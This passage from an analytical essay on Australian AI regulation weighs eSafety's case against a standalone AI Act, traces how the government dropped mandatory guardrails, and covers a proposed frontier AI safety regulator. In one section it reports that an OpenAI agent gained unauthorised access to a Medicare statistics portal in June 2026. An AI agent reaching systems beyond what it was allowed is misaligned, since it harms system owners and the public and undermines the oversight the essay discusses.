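eSafety also rejected a warning that the bill would chill free speech. Its argument, in the summary given by iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*, was that internet companies rely on engagement to make money. The implication is that they have a commercial reason not to delete more than they must. This is plausible for popular content. It is less reassuring for a small category of contentious posts that earns a platform very little, because a cautious company might give up that income to avoid even a modest risk of a huge fine.

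While critics such as Taylor thought the law reached too far into politics, a September commentary on the draft from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), argued that the duty was too narrow. Because the draft defined a safe online environment in terms of harmful content and conduct, the duty was unlikely to cover risks to elections, media freedom or fundamental rights, including free expression. Those risks are central to the European Union's Digital Services Act. A chatbot that misinforms voters might therefore fall outside the Australian duty.

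Age checks raised separate objections. The Senate committee examined whether the bill's measures were proportionate, how they would affect privacy and data security, and whether they would keep people from using lawful services. The Australian Human Rights Commission had told the 2025 inquiry that age checks should not be the default, and that a digital duty of care could be a more proportionate way to protect children. Parliament has now adopted both age checks and a duty of care. Inman Grant has defended age checks as one useful measure among several, and her office has relied on them against nudify services, but they do not stop an adult from using such a service to target an adult colleague.

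## Should AI have its own Act and its own regulator?

In 2023, eSafety and the other DP-REG regulators recommended strengthening existing law before considering a separate regime for AI. Parliament did so when it put the digital duty of care into the Online Safety Act.

In 2024, eSafety went a little further and supported the framework approach "in principle", which meant accepting a new AI law as long as existing regulators enforced it. It still opposed an AI Act with its own regulator.

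### The case against an AI Act

AI changes quickly, and eSafety doubted that a law about one technology could keep up. It also asked whether every new technology would need its own regime. Technology-neutral law does have an advantage, since the Online Safety Act's rules on intimate images already covered AI fakes when nudify services appeared. But the objection applies to the framework approach almost as much as to an AI Act. A framework law would also have to define AI and set a threshold for high risk, and Parliament would have to amend either law if it became outdated. Most of the proposed guardrails would probably have lasted, because a duty to test a model and keep records applies to any kind of model.

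eSafety's worry about duplication is more convincing. It already enforced testing and reporting duties against some AI services, and a standalone regulator might enforce similar ones again. The company behind a companion chatbot could have to satisfy eSafety that its tests for child abuse material were adequate, then satisfy an AI regulator with a different idea of an adequate test. DP-REG gave the example of transparency guardrails that would repeat the reports its members already required from digital platforms. Careful drafting could prevent much of this, for example through an exclusion like the one in Canada's draft law.

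Third, eSafety objected that an AI Act would confuse both companies and consumers. DP-REG explained that someone harmed by an AI-assisted decision may be unsure whether an AI regulator would take the complaint, or how to make one. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan, for example, may not know that software scored her application. If her right to complain depends on the use of AI, she cannot tell whether she has it, whereas a right to complain about the refusal itself would apply however the bank decided.

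This is a good reason to keep complaints with existing regulators, but a weaker reason to oppose a central regulator for testing and record-keeping, which do not depend on anyone complaining. The existing arrangement can be confusing too. A deepfake of a celebrity promoting a fake investment may concern the competition, privacy and communications regulators as well as eSafety. DP-REG accepted that no single regulator could fully deal with the problems raised by models that generate images, audio and video.

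### What eSafety wanted from a framework law

eSafety and DP-REG set almost identical conditions for the framework approach. To succeed, they wrote, it would need to:

- contain a common set of broad definitions
- state what it covers, and guide regulators on the options available to them
- let expert regulators enforce the guardrails proportionately, using their knowledge of the harms in their own fields
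- limit the burden on companies that already deal with a regulator
- make it easier for regulators to share information, so that companies do less work twice
- build regulators' ability to investigate AI, including their technical skills
- help regulators coordinate, for example by sending each complaint to the right one

eSafety thought a framework law could also bring the definitions in its codes, standards and Expectations closer together. For coordination, DP-REG pointed to Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which has its own chief executive and staff, and mentioned joint enforcement and appointing the same person to more than one regulator.

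Some of these conditions could conflict. If eSafety treats emotional harm as high-risk and another regulator does not, a company regulated by both could face two standards under one law. An AI Act with a single regulator would avoid this. Meeting the conditions would also cost money, and under a framework law, regulators without technical staff or shared information would each have to work out the same questions alone.

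eSafety had an interest in the answer, too. It told the department that a regulator's own legislation should remain the main source of its powers. An AI Act could have given another body authority over companies that eSafety already regulated, whereas the framework approach kept eSafety's role and came with a request for more skills. The other DP-REG members had the same interest, so their agreement adds less support than it might seem to. But the department had no such role to protect, and it also expected an AI Act to cause duplication. That objection holds up well even if one discounts eSafety's motives. The argument about the pace of technology does not, because it counts against eSafety's preferred option as well.

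### The case for an economy-wide law

Consumer and policy groups wanted AI rules that covered the whole economy. These groups included ACCAN, which represents phone and internet customers, and the think tank Per Capita. Some submitters wanted an AI commissioner. In November 2024, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence also recommended economy-wide legislation for high-risk uses.

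Their approach is strongest in regulating the companies that build AI systems. One developer might sell the same scoring software to an employer, a landlord and an insurer. A framework law might not cover that developer, as the department had warned. Under an AI Act, the developer would have to test the software properly before selling it. An AI commissioner could also employ specialists whom small regulators would struggle to hire, though those specialists might know little about grooming or consumer credit.

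In *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, Fraser (2026), a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, made a related case for the guardrails. Fraser noted that they would have placed basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency on AI providers and deployers in high-impact settings across the economy. The government's own consultation had found existing laws inadequate. This is a good argument against relying on existing law alone, but eSafety also thought in 2024 that existing law was not enough. It supported the guardrails and disagreed with the groups about who should enforce them.

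Two Coalition senators on the committee, McGrath and Reynolds, were more worried about the burden of regulating at all. In their *Dissenting report*, they wanted any AI framework to protect cyber security, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions without infringing on the opportunities AI offers. eSafety had a narrower concern when it warned of the regulatory burden of an AI Act. It objected to making companies answer to two regulators for the same thing, but still wanted them to have the duties.

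### How the government dropped the guardrails

Ed Husic, the industry minister who had led the work on guardrails, lost the portfolio to Tim Ayres in a reshuffle in May 2025. That August, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, published an interim report on data and digital technology. It recommended treating AI-specific regulation as a last resort and pausing work on the guardrails until reviews of existing law were complete.

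eSafety replied in September. In eSafety's *Harnessing data and digital technology interim report* submission, the office agreed that government should start by reviewing existing frameworks. If it found gaps, it should strengthen those frameworks "rather than pursue a standalone legislative approach specific to AI". eSafety now wrote that technology-specific regulation had "generally proved ineffective and cumbersome", though it gave no examples. It added that AI-specific rules could lead to separate rules for other technologies, and that these might fail to cover products that combine several of them.

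The submission opened by arguing that online harm reduces productivity, the Commission's own subject, as well as consumer trust, and that companies can compete on safety features. Most of the rest described eSafety's existing powers and programmes. The office looked to the 67 recommendations of the Online Safety Act review and the planned duty of care for reform in its own field.

eSafety did not repeat its support for mandatory guardrails or for a framework law. It never withdrew that support, and a framework law enforced by existing regulators is arguably not "standalone". But a reader of the 2025 submission alone could easily conclude that eSafety wanted no new AI law of any kind, which was not its position a year earlier. The change suited the Commission's argument for a pause.

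The government published its National AI Plan in December 2025. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), says that existing laws will "remain the foundation" for managing AI risks and that regulators will keep responsibility for harms in their own fields. It does not mention the mandatory guardrails. Fraser wrote that the government had abandoned them "with almost no explanation" after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice. The government also spent 15 months and $200,000 convening an AI expert body, which it scrapped in February 2026.

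The plan was closest to option 1, under which each agency looks after its own laws. eSafety kept responsibility for online safety, and the department cited the online safety codes as an example of action already under way. But the plan's safety chapter contained neither the guardrails nor the shared definitions that eSafety had supported in 2024.

It did offer some help with technical skills. A new AI Safety Institute would test AI systems, share what it learned and advise existing regulators, who would report any gaps in the law. Fraser thought its budget of $29.9 million over four years was far too small. That is about $7.5 million a year, compared with close to $50 million for eSafety. The institute has to study the most advanced models as well as support regulators in every field.

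The government tabled its response to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the committee's final report. In it, the Australian Government (2026) described AI as a general-purpose technology and compared it to electricity. The comparison fits the plan's approach, since governments mostly regulate what people do with electricity through the laws on each use. But power stations and wiring also have their own safety rules, which favours the committee's position.

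The policy began to change again in July, when *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, announced an Office of AI in the prime minister's department and a set of Australian Standards for AI, which the government expected to put into law early in 2027. The law firm White & Case saw this as a reversal, concluding in its *Australian AI Update* that the government now thought AI needed "purpose-built regulation". The announcement was mostly about data centres, their use of power and water, and control over creative work. A few days later, ministers set out AI safety priorities and put an existing portfolio in charge of each. The communications minister would lead on the duty of care, so the government was still using existing institutions in eSafety's field.

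### The Medicare breach and a new AI regulator

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal connected with Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

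ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the breach was illegal. This is a harder case for existing law than a deepfake. The Online Safety Act can treat a fake image like a real one, but a law written for people who break into computers may not fit a company whose software did so without being instructed to. The industry department had already noted in 2024 that many laws assume a human acts and decides.

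A joint select committee of Parliament, set up in August to examine AI, sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Reporting is one of the lighter duties, so his support for it is little indication of how OpenAI would view outside experts in its offices.

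On 10 November, Albanese announced an AI safety regulator for "frontier" companies, those that make the most advanced models. The companies would have to:

- let independent evaluators examine their models
- identify and manage serious risks
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior", when a model acts against its developer's intentions

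The regulator could impose significant penalties, though the government has not yet said how large they would be. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had ordered after the breach. One was to consider changing the criminal law. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This resembles the digital duty of care, except that a breach would be a crime.

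The joint committee's final report came later in November and made more than 40 recommendations. It backed the proposed regulator and called for a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, as Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported. It also recommended that AI companies pay creators whose work they use for training. Several technology executives called the recommendations a solid start if government acted on them, according to Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*. The government has not yet responded.

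### Would the new regulator overlap with eSafety?

The proposed regulator would have a much narrower remit than the one in option 3. It would supervise the few companies that build frontier models, not every employer or bank that uses AI in a high-risk way. The proposal has so far focused mainly on security, which eSafety has never claimed as its field. The new regulator would be the obvious one to investigate if another agent broke into a hospital's database. But eSafety would handle a nudify service built on a small, freely available model, because neither the model nor the service would be at the frontier.

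A general chatbot from a frontier company is a harder case because both regulators could be involved. If the chatbot encouraged a 14-year-old to stop eating, eSafety could ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps under the duty of care. The AI regulator could ask whether the company had identified and managed a serious risk, or whether the reply was misaligned behaviour that the company should have reported. The AI regulator's involvement would depend on how the law defines "serious" and "misaligned", and the government has not published a bill. If both regulators investigated, they might want the same test results from the company.

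For such cases, eSafety's 2024 conditions are still useful. The law could require the two bodies to share information and agree on which leads. It could also let eSafety use the AI Safety Institute's evaluations, so the company doesn't have to repeat its tests for a second regulator.

eSafety's other objections have less force against this proposal. Officials define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability, so the definition moves with the technology, although a company near the edge may not know whether it is covered. Consumers are unlikely to be confused by a regulator that deals mainly with developers. eSafety is itself a precedent for a specialist regulator. Australia created the office in 2015 to deal with harm online, and eSafety describes itself as the first government agency of its kind in the world.

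Inman Grant does not seem to have commented publicly on the proposed regulator. In November she asked for online safety regulators to have the power and skill to examine AI systems independently. Granting that request would give eSafety some of the same work as the new body, and both would need the same scarce specialists. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, raised the shortage when the government announced its plan, asking "Where are those people in the plan?"

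eSafety itself may also change shape. McConvey reported in October 2026 on a proposal to replace the single commissioner with a multi-member body to handle enforcement. Several members could share the work of a regulator whose fines may now reach 5% of a company's global revenue, and such large decisions would no longer rest on one person's judgement. They might also take longer to agree when an image is spreading and a victim wants it removed. Inman Grant's term ends on 15 January 2027, before the government expects to legislate its AI standards, so whoever leads eSafety next will probably have to settle where its work stops and the AI regulator's begins.
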